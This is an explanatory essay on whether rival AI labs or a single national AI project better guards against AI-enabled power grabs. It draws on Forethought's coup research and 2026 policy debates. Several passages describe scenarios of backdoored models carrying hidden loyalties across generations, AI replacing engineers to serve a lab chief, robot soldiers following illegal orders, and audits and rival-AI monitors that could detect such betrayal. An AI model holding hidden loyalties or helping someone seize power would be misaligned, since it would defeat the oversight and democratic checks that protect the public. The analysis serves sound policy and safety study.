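# Several competing AI labs versus one national AI project as a check on power

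## What is being compared, and who holds frontier AI now

A handful of organizations can build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. In the United States, all of them are private companies, and they compete hard with one another. Some officials and researchers want the government to merge them into a single national program to tighten security or pool computing power. Opponents answer that rivalry between labs protects against tyranny better than either public or private ownership does. Others think the checks inside an organization matter more than how many organizations there are or who owns them.

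Suppose a president, a general or the chief executive of an AI lab tried to use AI to seize power. With several labs at roughly the same level, a competitor might have AI good enough to notice or stop the attempt. Its engineers could, for example, test a suspicious model or lend Congress tools as strong as the plotter's. If the labs merged into one national project, nearly everyone with comparable systems would either work for that project or live in another country.

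### How AI changes a power grab

A *power grab* is an attempt by a person or small group to take or keep control of a state outside its lawful limits. Examples include a general who sends tanks to the parliament and an elected president who cancels the next election to stay in office. An *AI-enabled coup* is a power grab in which AI does work that once needed many cooperating people.

Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey and clerks to process the paperwork, and any of those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, argues that sufficiently capable systems would remove this check. It estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system around the clock, provided each copy ran as efficiently as a human brain. A plotter would not have to automate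 the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

The study concerns AI that beats top human experts at things like weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and in April 2025 that was a forecast. Parts of it have since come closer. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model named Mythos from the general public because of its skill at finding software flaws, and was giving it only to selected technology firms and organizations responsible for critical software, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

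That release policy had a defensible purpose, but it is also a mild case of *exclusive access*, in which a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else. This is what most worries people who study coups. It can arise between organizations, when one lab pulls away from the rest or the rest drop out. It can also arise inside a single lab, when executives or officials reserve the best system for themselves and AI has replaced the researchers who would otherwise have used it too. Adding rival labs directly affects the gap between organizations but has much less effect on who can use the best model within each one.

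Forethought names lab leaders, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. A president and a lab chief would start from opposite positions. The president already commands the army and the civil service, and lacks only AI that will obey orders people would refuse. The obvious way to get it is to ask openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under threat of war rushes to buy robot soldiers, whose makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. In some circumstances the robots then carry out an illegal order, without anyone having needed to act in secret.

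The head of an AI lab controls AI systems but no troops, so taking power would depend on a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than the people or institutions it is supposed to act for. The lab head first replaces human engineers with obedient AI, then orders that AI to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which passes it on to its successors. Years later the army buys systems descended from those models, and they pass its safety tests. By the time military inspectors examine them, the loyalty was built in several generations earlier, inside a company, possibly with no human witness.

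A second lab would play a different role depending on whether the schemer is a chief executive or a president. It is a technical competitor to the chief executive, with the skill to find the hidden allegiance and a commercial reason to publish it. But a president's government can regulate, sue, buy from or threaten the lab.

A state-owned project would also have a chief who could seize power. Forethought imagines a "Project Prometheus", which the US government launches in 2030 to bring all frontier development under one authority. Its appointed director replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him, builds secret loyalties into everything the project makes, and eventually has combat robots surround the White House. He usurps the president's power from a position like that of a lab chief, except that he works for the government and has no competitors.

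### One or many, public or private

In this comparison, a *center of AI capability* is a public or private organization that can train and run frontier AI under its own control. A *national project* is a single government-controlled program that replaces or absorbs a country's separate frontier labs.

People often argue as though the choice lay between "the government's project" and "the companies". That runs together how many centers there are and who owns them, and the two can vary separately:

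| | Private ownership | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|
| **One center** | Private monopoly. Example: a lab automates its own research, pulls away, and its competitors give up | One state project. Example: an AI program on the lines of the Manhattan Project that absorbs the existing labs |
| **Several centers** | Several private labs. Example: the United States in December 2026 | Several public labs. Example: none in frontier AI; the nearest parallel is American nuclear weapons design, where Los Alamos and Livermore are rivals |

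The private monopoly is not a filler cell. Forethought points out that frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, with enormous costs up front and low costs for each extra customer, and that a lab whose AI speeds up its own research might leave the others behind quickly. The field was already narrow in April 2025, when only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific questions. Anyone who objects to a national project because it would have no domestic rivals should object to a private monopoly on the same ground. (The private monopoly would at least face a government separate from itself, for whatever that government could still do without comparable AI.)

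The cell for several public labs gets little attention, and it shows why the definition of a center includes "under its own control". Los Alamos and Livermore compete over designs, but both belong to the same federal department and answer to the same president. If the director of one lab were the plotter, the other lab would be a real second center, but if the president were the plotter, the two would count for little more than one. Labs under several allied governments would differ because no one president would control them all.

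In practice, the answers to the two questions affect each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note on merging the Western labs, notes that there is only one president and that a government's attention is limited. The fewer the projects, the more closely the US government is likely to involve itself with each. A merger would therefore tend to bring lab and government closer together, even if the merged lab stayed formally private. Conversely, a government that steers five private labs closely enough can move some way toward having a single project.

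### The centers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, make the strongest publicly available models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, also train large models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists these five and the chipmaker Nvidia as the firms at a White House meeting on frontier AI safety in September 2026. That list is a fair guide to which companies the government regards as the industry. Public releases understate what the leading labs have, because a lab may withhold its best system, as with Mythos.

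China also has frontier labs, some months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek, which released its V4 model in the spring of 2026, is among the best known. These labs are mostly private or partly private firms that compete fiercely. The Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach to them as "state steering", in which the party already has so much leverage through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned companies that it has little need to seize them. Seizure might also drive away the engineers who make the labs valuable. Chinese labs are an awkward check on an American power grab. One of them might well have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in an American model, but an American judge or general would have good reason to distrust the accusation.

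The developers of open-weight models publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the closed American models by months. A university or newspaper that downloads one can run it but cannot train the next one, so it does not become a center of AI capability. But open weights do limit exclusive access, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The access that remains exclusive is to whatever the best closed models can do and open models cannot.

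No US government agency trains frontier AI yet, though the military is a very large customer of the private labs that do. The Pentagon's AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office leads the department's deployment of AI, and its new name changes no regulation and marks no technical milestone (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The contractor Palantir built its flagship system, Maven. The department's generative AI portal offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use, it planned to move its classified AI workloads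 to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

The nearest thing to a government center exists in a budget request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* refers to $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal". The official source, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), has the same sum under the duller heading of "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". (Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The stated aim is to stop buying scattered clusters of AI chips piecemeal and to build shared, government-owned computing instead. The money would pay for

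- a common backbone of AI infrastructure,
- regional computing centers at home and abroad, to support a "strategic training core" and operations alongside the military's combatant commands,
- containerized computing for use in the field, and
- some capacity that contractors would own and run.

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives a smaller figure, $29.5 billion, for an "AI Arsenal initiative" of hardened data centers cleared for secret work. The initiative is presumably part of the same plan.

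With a "training core," the state would own machines to train models, which is one ingredient of a center, but it would still lack others. The request doesn't specify a model for the core to train or research staff to train it, and it contains no plan to replace the private labs. The core might only adapt commercial models to classified data. The request is also modest in scale. Alphabet, Google's parent, forecast $190 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to *Government control of AI has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The Pentagon's whole multi-year request is about a quarter of that.

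Congress may never provide the money. All $46 billion sits in a $350 billion package that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. In July, Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reported that senior Republican appropriators were already unenthusiastic about the idea. (Lackey's firm sells planning software to the military and wants more AI money in the budget, so this report went against its interests.) After the November midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that the bill was probably no longer an option. Two weeks later the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators moved nearly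 $69 billion of what the White House had wanted into the ordinary defense budget, but their priorities were missile defense, drones and munitions.

### From voluntary testing to state ownership

*Nationalization* means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. A government can also gain a great deal of control over labs through contracts, orders and rules while they stay privately owned. The growth of this control is called *soft nationalization*. There is no sharp line between it and ordinary regulation, and reasonable people will disagree about where one ends and the other begins.

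The Cairo Review describes four stages of government involvement in AI labs. The first, visibility, includes both voluntary testing and required reporting. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, runs voluntary evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, then took the page down. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the second stage, conditional permission, officials have a say over risky deployments and who may use a model. The third, operational integration, brings classified development work, secure facilities and government priority on a lab's computing capacity. The last stage is hard nationalization, which would probably happen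 only after a crisis or after the earlier stages had disappointed the government.

In December 2026, formal US policy is close to the mild end. Trump's executive order of June 2 rejected licensing for frontier models and set up a voluntary arrangement under which labs give the government access 30 days before release. On September 29, the president and the heads of the leading firms signed a voluntary accord on safety standards. It provides for independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has been considering giving the accord legal force.

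In particular cases, officials have gone further than any of these texts. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Transformer noted that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its relations with an administration it was already fighting. Dean Ball, who had advised that administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Around June the government directed a temporary restriction on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's next Mythos model, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem limited and had judged the model ready for release.

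The Cairo Review concluded in mid-2026 that soft nationalization was "already underway" and that formal nationalization was not close. That still looks right, though government control is uneven. It is strongest where a model has obvious uses in hacking or war, and it depends more on the labs' need for official goodwill than on law. On the four-stage scale, the country has most of the first stage, improvised parts of the second, and some of the third through military contracts.

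Government ownership of AI labs has come up only marginally. In June, Trump showed interest in public equity stakes in the leading labs, and the government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Minority stakes would leave the number of separate labs unchanged, but they would give the president a shareholder's say in several labs at once. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, though this reads more like contingency planning than a program.

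## The case for several independent centers, public or private

Most opponents of nationalization object to government ownership, but the most detailed argument against merging the American labs concerns how many labs would remain. It would apply just as well to a merger arranged by private investors. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this argument for Forethought in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. They asked what would change if the West had one project, instead of several, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking.

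### What a merger would remove

If five labs merged into one project, it would have all their chips and staff, making it more powerful than any of them was before. It would also lose its most competent critics, because the researchers who used to probe competitors' released models, and could win customers for their employer by finding problems, would all work for the project. Academics and civil servants may still want to expose malpractice, but they would have weaker AI to do it with. Forethought adds that competition gives labs a reason to guarantee that their AI serves the public and doesn't favor its developer. A project without competitors would have much less reason to offer such a guarantee.

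Competition also gets strong AI to more people, sooner and for less money, because a lab that withholds its best model for a year loses customers to a lab that sells a slightly worse one now. A single national project wouldn't face that pressure, so courts, newspapers, opposition parties and ordinary companies would fall further behind whoever ran it.

The White House and a single national project would also be weak checks on each other. With only one project to watch, the White House would be closer to it. The project would gain resources that no AI company has, such as classified data and the government's legal powers, and the president would gain the best AI in the country.

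These effects make each other worse. A president who wanted AI to help rig an election would need only one director's cooperation. No competitor would sell the opposition an equally good system, and few engineers outside the project could work out what was happening.

Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups adds three more problems with a single project. One is that outsiders couldn't check whether its AI had secret loyalties, because the project would know far more than anyone else about how to plant and detect them. The project could run its own *alignment audit*, an investigation of whether an AI system has hidden objectives such as secret loyalties. But AI would do much of the auditing, and that AI might have the same secret loyalty as the system under inspection. A second lab of similar skill could audit the system with AI that the first lab hadn't built.

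A single project with a large lead also creates a problem after deployment, because no other lab has a comparable AI to monitor the project's AI. If two labs are about equally good, the military can have one lab's AI monitor the other's where a betrayal would be disastrous, such as in the command of armed drones. The monitor doesn't need to discover a hidden loyalty beforehand, as long as it notices the betrayal in time for someone to react.

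Finally, if a single project supplied all of the armed forces' AI, one secret loyalty or software flaw could be in every system at once. Forethought recommends that the military use several suppliers, so that no one of them could bring about a coup by corrupting its own products. But four robot makers are no safer than one if they all use the same lab's AI to design and pilot their robots, because that lab could subvert them all. The military therefore has to count the frontier developers its contractors rely on, not just the contractors.

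### How sure Forethought is

Hadshar and Davidson think it is "very unclear" whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They think anyone very confident that centralizing would be good is making a mistake.

Forethought lists several ways its guess against merging the labs could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could protect its models from theft, or perhaps regulation can't stop separate labs from racing each other recklessly. If China didn't speed up in response, a merger would lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. Somebody might also invent safeguards for a merged project that would hold, though Forethought had seen nothing convincing. Finally, a good merged project might be politically achievable at a time when every achievable version of separate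 labs was bad.

The choice between one project and several also depends on which disaster a person fears most. A person can seize power with AI only if the AI does what that person wants, at least for a while. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control will care less about which humans control it, and may accept a higher risk of dictatorship if merging the labs would make the AI safer. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%, lower than many in the field. They doubted that this risk outweighed the danger of concentrated power, but they hadn't modeled the comparison. A reader who puts the chance at 50% could accept the rest of their reasoning and still favor a merger.

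Lastly, centralization might be inevitable, which would make the argument for several centers pointless. People who think so usually cite rising costs. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a second project has a reason to enter the market whenever total revenue is more than double the cost of training. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two labs can each take $125 billion and still make money. This is a bit too optimistic, because two competing labs would cut prices. If that shrank the market to $180 billion, each lab would get $90 billion and lose $10 billion. So revenue has to be more than double the training cost even after prices fall. Hadshar and Davidson also point to antitrust law, and to the government's long practice of working through defense contractors without merging them. These are decent reasons to doubt that a single project is certain, but they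 don't show that five labs will survive.

### Number and ownership

The claim that merging the labs is risky is fairly modest. A stronger claim is that having several independent centers protects against a power grab better than either public or private ownership does. Someone could accept the first claim and still think ownership matters just as much as the number of centers.

The test of the stronger thesis is which of the protections that several private labs provide would remain in the two cases that people seldom discuss.

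| Protection | Private monopoly | Several public labs under one president |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors who can expose or audit a hidden loyalty | Lost | Kept against a lab director, doubtful against the president |
| Commercial pressure to share strong AI | Lost | Lost, unless the labs sell to the public |
| Distance from the executive | Reduced | Lost |
| Rival AI to monitor AI in high-stakes settings | Lost | Kept against a lab director, doubtful against the president |
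| More than one source of military AI | Lost | Kept |

A private monopoly would keep some distance from the government but lose nearly all the other benefits of having several independent centers. The stronger thesis, that there should be several such centers, whether public or private, is therefore also an argument against a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI, or any deal that left one company with all the best chips.

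Several public labs would check power better than people usually assume, but only if different people controlled them. For example, Congress could fund and supervise one lab, California could run another, and an allied government could run a third. These labs would have no commercial reason to share strong AI, so the law would have to require it. Nobody has proposed exactly this, and it might be slow and expensive. But the case for several independent centers implies it, and people who reject the idea as absurd are probably more concerned with ownership than they realize.

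Forethought makes only the modest claim. It advises against centralization "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks", and it sees a serious danger of coups even with several equally capable companies. It also gives some weight to ownership, since it prefers a public-private partnership to nationalization if the government does create a central project. Hadshar and Davidson also think the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the gap between one project and several, which is hard to reconcile with ranking the number of projects above everything else.

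### Older versions of the argument

James Madison made a similar argument about branches of government in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). To stop power from gradually collecting in one department, he wanted to give the officials in each the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. The officials didn't have to be virtuous, since defending their own powers would be enough. The rival labs in Forethought's argument check each other in the same way, because they have the skill to expose each other and commercial reasons to do it.

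The analogy to Madison's separation of powers supports several public centers as readily as several private ones, because the branches he described are all public. But it also shows how little a rival lab can do alone. Congress can impeach a president or cut off money, while Anthropic has no such power over OpenAI. It can publish what it finds, refuse to take part, or lend its tools to a court or a congressional committee, but somebody with legal power then has to act.

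The twentieth-century versions of this argument are about economic power. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the only reason nobody has complete power over us is that many people, acting independently, control the means of production. Whoever controlled them all would have complete power, whether the nominal owner was a dictator or "society" as a whole. This is quite close to the view that the number of independent centers matters more than who owns them, although Hayek thought private property kept control divided.

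Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), was more concerned with keeping economic and political power in separate hands, so that one could check the other. He also considered cases where technology makes a monopoly unavoidable. He reluctantly judged that a private monopoly might be less bad than a public or regulated one, if it was tolerable at all, because he thought a private monopoly gives way more easily than a government one when conditions change. That counts against treating the two as equals, but the objection is weaker for AI than for railroads, because a monopolist whose AI does its research might be the one causing the changes.

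A different tradition objects to concentrated power even when nobody abuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. On this view, a national project strong enough to dominate people would wrong them even if its director were decent. The director would also depend on very few people, and having to depend on others is a large part of what keeps powerful people decent.

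People could also lose their freedom without a coup. In an interview, Hadshar described a future in which an elite has such capable AI that elections, laws and strikes continue but no longer constrain that elite. Rival labs might be a weaker check on this than on a coup plot, because there would be no single crime to expose.

### Who makes the case now

Few of the people who now argue against centralized AI are as indifferent to ownership as the strong thesis requires, and Adam Thierer is not one of them. His *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) responds to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and to officials who had discussed smaller stakes. Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning full state ownership, and "soft" versions with equity stakes or profit-sharing.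 His main reason is that market competition leads to discoveries that officials wouldn't make, so he would presumably dislike five public labs almost as much as one.

Thierer's position and the strong thesis do lead to the same conclusion about Sanders's bill, but for different reasons. Sanders wants the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm Americans, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). Such a veto would reduce the labs' independence far more than a minority stake would.

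David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar, argued in August 2025 that the likeliest AI dystopia was a combination of corporate and state power. In a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, he said that having several strong private companies made this harder to bring about. He counted five major American companies competing at the frontier and was pleased that none had pulled far ahead. By June 2026, he was warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He said that conservatives should fear a central government AI even more than a central bank digital currency, as Ma reported. Sacks is an investor, and his firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House, according to Fortune (2025).

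In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, similarly calls a centralized partnership between government and "Big AI" the ultimate threat. Like Sacks, Swanson mainly fears that government and corporate power will combine, which could happen with one company or several.

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks very powerful AI should stay in private hands under light regulation. In an interview with Mounk, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, he asked listeners to imagine that the government owned every bank and could see and control all their spending. He said people in that position would have no practical liberty. But the danger in this example comes mostly from one owner having every bank, since a private company in that position could also watch and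 block every payment. The government would be worse because it also has police and prisons, but a second bank with a different owner would help in either case.

In *Clawed*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, Ball warns against assuming that "democratic" control of AI means government control. Handing AI to elected officials makes control of it less democratic if those officials are the people trying to escape democratic limits. This weakens a common argument for a national project, that elected officials should run something so important.

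In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team that would shape its policy on frontier AI. On Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that a government monopoly could lead to very scary outcomes for civil liberties, whoever was president. He thinks broad diffusion will protect the labs from confiscation, because once every bank, university and industry depends on AI, too many powerful institutions will have a stake in it for the government to dare to seize the labs. Ball now works for a company with much to lose from nationalization, although he held similar views before he took the job. *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* mentions that he also worries about private power, specifically "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion.

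Others fear private and public concentration about equally, which brings them nearer to the strong thesis. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that labs which control access to the frontier start to see themselves as its governors. He grants that many of their leaders are thoughtful, but good intentions "are not a governance system." Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is afraid of big government, big business and big mobs alike. In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Buterin argues for spreading technology, and control over it, on purpose. (Decentralization is also Ethereum's main selling point.)

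The most prominent statement came from Mark Zuckerberg, who called balance of power "the foundation of safety" in an op-ed on July 28, 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The heads of several AI companies published rival manifestos that month, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* grouped them by what each leader feared. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang feared a small group of gatekeepers, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them.

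Meta published a much longer version, *The Future is for Everyone*, on August 10. In it, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He wants people and businesses to have many different AI agents that check each other, and adds that several frontier labs, whose models have different values, would strengthen the balance. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for the leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He objects to concentrating power in individuals, businesses, governments or AI itself, and does not rank these dangers.

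But most of the essay is about broad access, which is different from having several centers. A billion people with agents from Meta would all have the same supplier. Their AI lawyers might not be equally good either, since Meta plans to auction extra computing power to users. Zuckerberg also wants labs to give the government partly trained versions of new models before any public release, so that officials can fix security holes in critical systems. That may be sensible, but it would give the executive branch a regular head start over the people who are supposed to check it.

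Meta has an obvious interest in this, because it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and would benefit if people distrusted closed models. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open AI was important, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Huang's company sells chips to most of the industry and does better with many customers than with one.

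All of these writers assume that the alternative to concentration is mostly private. Chessen and Martell (2025) do not. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, they argue that secret, centralized development would put power in the hands of a few, yet they want a huge public program modeled on the Apollo moon landings. It would be open and civilian, fund varied lines of research, and help AI spread through the economy. Their plan shows that a government can spend on a national scale without putting all frontier AI in one organization, though they don't propose several public labs.

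### What the argument assumes

Rival labs protect against a power grab only if at least one of them can see what is happening, is willing to act on it, is independent of whoever is attempting it, and is close enough in capability to help stop it.

Competing labs have a limited ability to inspect each other's models. A lab can test a competitor's model once it is on sale, but not one that only the competitor's chief executive uses. Labs run their models internally for months before release, and Forethought found in April 2025 that they were not required to disclose publicly what those models could do. A thorough audit also requires training data and code, which labs are especially reluctant to show competitors.

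A lab's willingness to resist a plot is most doubtful when the plotter is its biggest customer or its regulator. The labs could also collude, which is much easier for a handful of companies than for hundreds.

Labs can lose their independence by sharing an owner, a chip supplier or a president. Their models can also become less independent through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meta defends distillation as a way for open models to catch up, and it may well help them do that. But a model trained on a competitor's outputs might pick up hidden habits along with the skills, which would make it less reliable for finding problems in the original.

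The assumption Zuckerberg himself finds hardest to defend is that the labs will be close in capability. He accepts that self-improving AI might get at least 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A lab with a fraction of the world's computing power could then outmatch everyone else combined. One of his hopes is that several labs will reach this point at about the same time.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much these assumptions matter. Suppose each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of holding for a given rival, independently of the others. All four then hold about 41% of the time, so a single rival is a poor safeguard. With four such rivals, the chance that at least one meets all the conditions is about 88%. This increase is the basic case for several centers, but the calculation assumes that the rivals' failures are unrelated. If one president can frighten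 all four labs at once, or one lab gets far ahead of all the others, then four rivals may be little better than one.

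## The case for one national project

Supporters of a national project also worry about a few people holding too much power, but they think five competing labs give five unelected groups a chance to take it. They add that competition makes labs careless, and that no private company can guard a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, against foreign spies.

### Who has proposed what

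Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The legal form might be a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies, with the labs in roughly the position of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Aschenbrenner thought some such project was inevitable but not necessarily good, and he complained that hardly anyone was working out how its checks and balances would operate. No such project exists as of December 2026, but his forecast runs through 2028.

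In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. It proposed multiyear contracts and funding for the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and priority for their supplies. The government could do all of that with five separate labs, so this recommendation, the most official endorsement of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, doesn't clearly endorse merging them.

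For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project might succeed or fail. Their firm, Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They want much more government involvement, mainly because they consider the labs' security grossly inadequate. But they leave open whether the state should nationalize the labs or contract with them, and many of their recommendations would make sense without a national project.

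In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He was thinking aloud, and OpenAI has not offered to become a government project.

The more recent calls come from the left and stem more from concern about private wealth than from fear of China. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Research would go to national labs that answer to Congress, and the data centers would become local or regional utilities, like waterworks. The public would get open models that aren't funded by advertising, and the country would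 stop paying for several near-identical training runs.

This would be public ownership, but not a single project. Google, Meta and xAI would still be private, and even the nationalized computing power would have many local owners. The result is closer to the neglected arrangement of several public labs alongside some private ones, and it shares that arrangement's weakness against a president.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column for the news site Zeteo, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) objects that people outside the labs can't tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He thinks a private company should not be proposing how many deaths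 the public should tolerate.

Many readers took the column as a call for a bailout. Ackerman (2026) reposted it three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, with a new preface replying that the owners should get nothing. He called control of AI "a sovereignty question" and suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets a president prioritize government orders and direct scarce materials. Confiscating a company would go well beyond that, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman's stated aim is to get the American left comfortable with talking about taking industries from oligarchs, so it may be unfair to read him as offering a legal plan. The government could also confiscate the companies without merging them.

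Senator Bernie Sanders's plan is often discussed alongside a single national project, but it need not merge the labs. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A public fund would hold the shares and pay Americans dividends, as Alaska does with oil money. The government would get votes and equal representation on each company's board. The smaller stakes that interested Trump need not merge the labs either.

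If the government owned shares in AI companies, it would want its investment to do well, and voters who got checks from Anthropic's profits would have a reason to oppose slowing Anthropic down. Both incentives could make the government less willing to restrain the labs. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspect that AI companies like the idea of public stakes because they expect to gain more from favorable policy than they give up in stock. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the companies' energy use and have the government build its own AI.

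### Who should be in command

Aschenbrenner thinks that if private labs build superintelligence, individual chief executives might be able to "literally coup the US government" without their employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of those employees. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks a low-ranking employee might manage something similar, because the labs' internal controls in 2024 were so poor that a rogue insider could go unnoticed. Each additional lab is another place where someone could attempt a coup, though it might also obstruct an attempt made at another lab.

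Private companies make components for American nuclear weapons, but no company may possess a finished bomb, and Americans don't rely on rival private arsenals to control their government's weapons. In Aschenbrenner's account, courts, elections, the Constitution, and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain the government. These institutions have survived for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs, he says, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

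A state project would also have legal duties that no private lab has. Congress could refuse to fund it, a court could order it to stop, and voters could remove the president in charge of it. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm its senior officials. He points out that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he doesn't want to repeat that. Harris and Harris call for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that "no single person or group can wield this technology unchecked". They also call for a planned "offramp" that would eventually put the technology in ordinary people's hands.

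Appeals to market competition don't really answer this argument. Rivals may keep a lab's chief honest, but they don't make that person answerable to people who don't buy the product. A citizen who dislikes what Anthropic or xAI is building has no vote on it.

However, a legal limit binds a project only if someone outside can tell when the project breaks it. Everyone notices a nuclear explosion, but if a project's director had its AI secretly read the opposition's email, or trained the next model to favor him, a senator touring the data center would see the same racks of computers as before. In a merged project, nearly everyone with the skill and AI needed to detect such abuses would work for the director.

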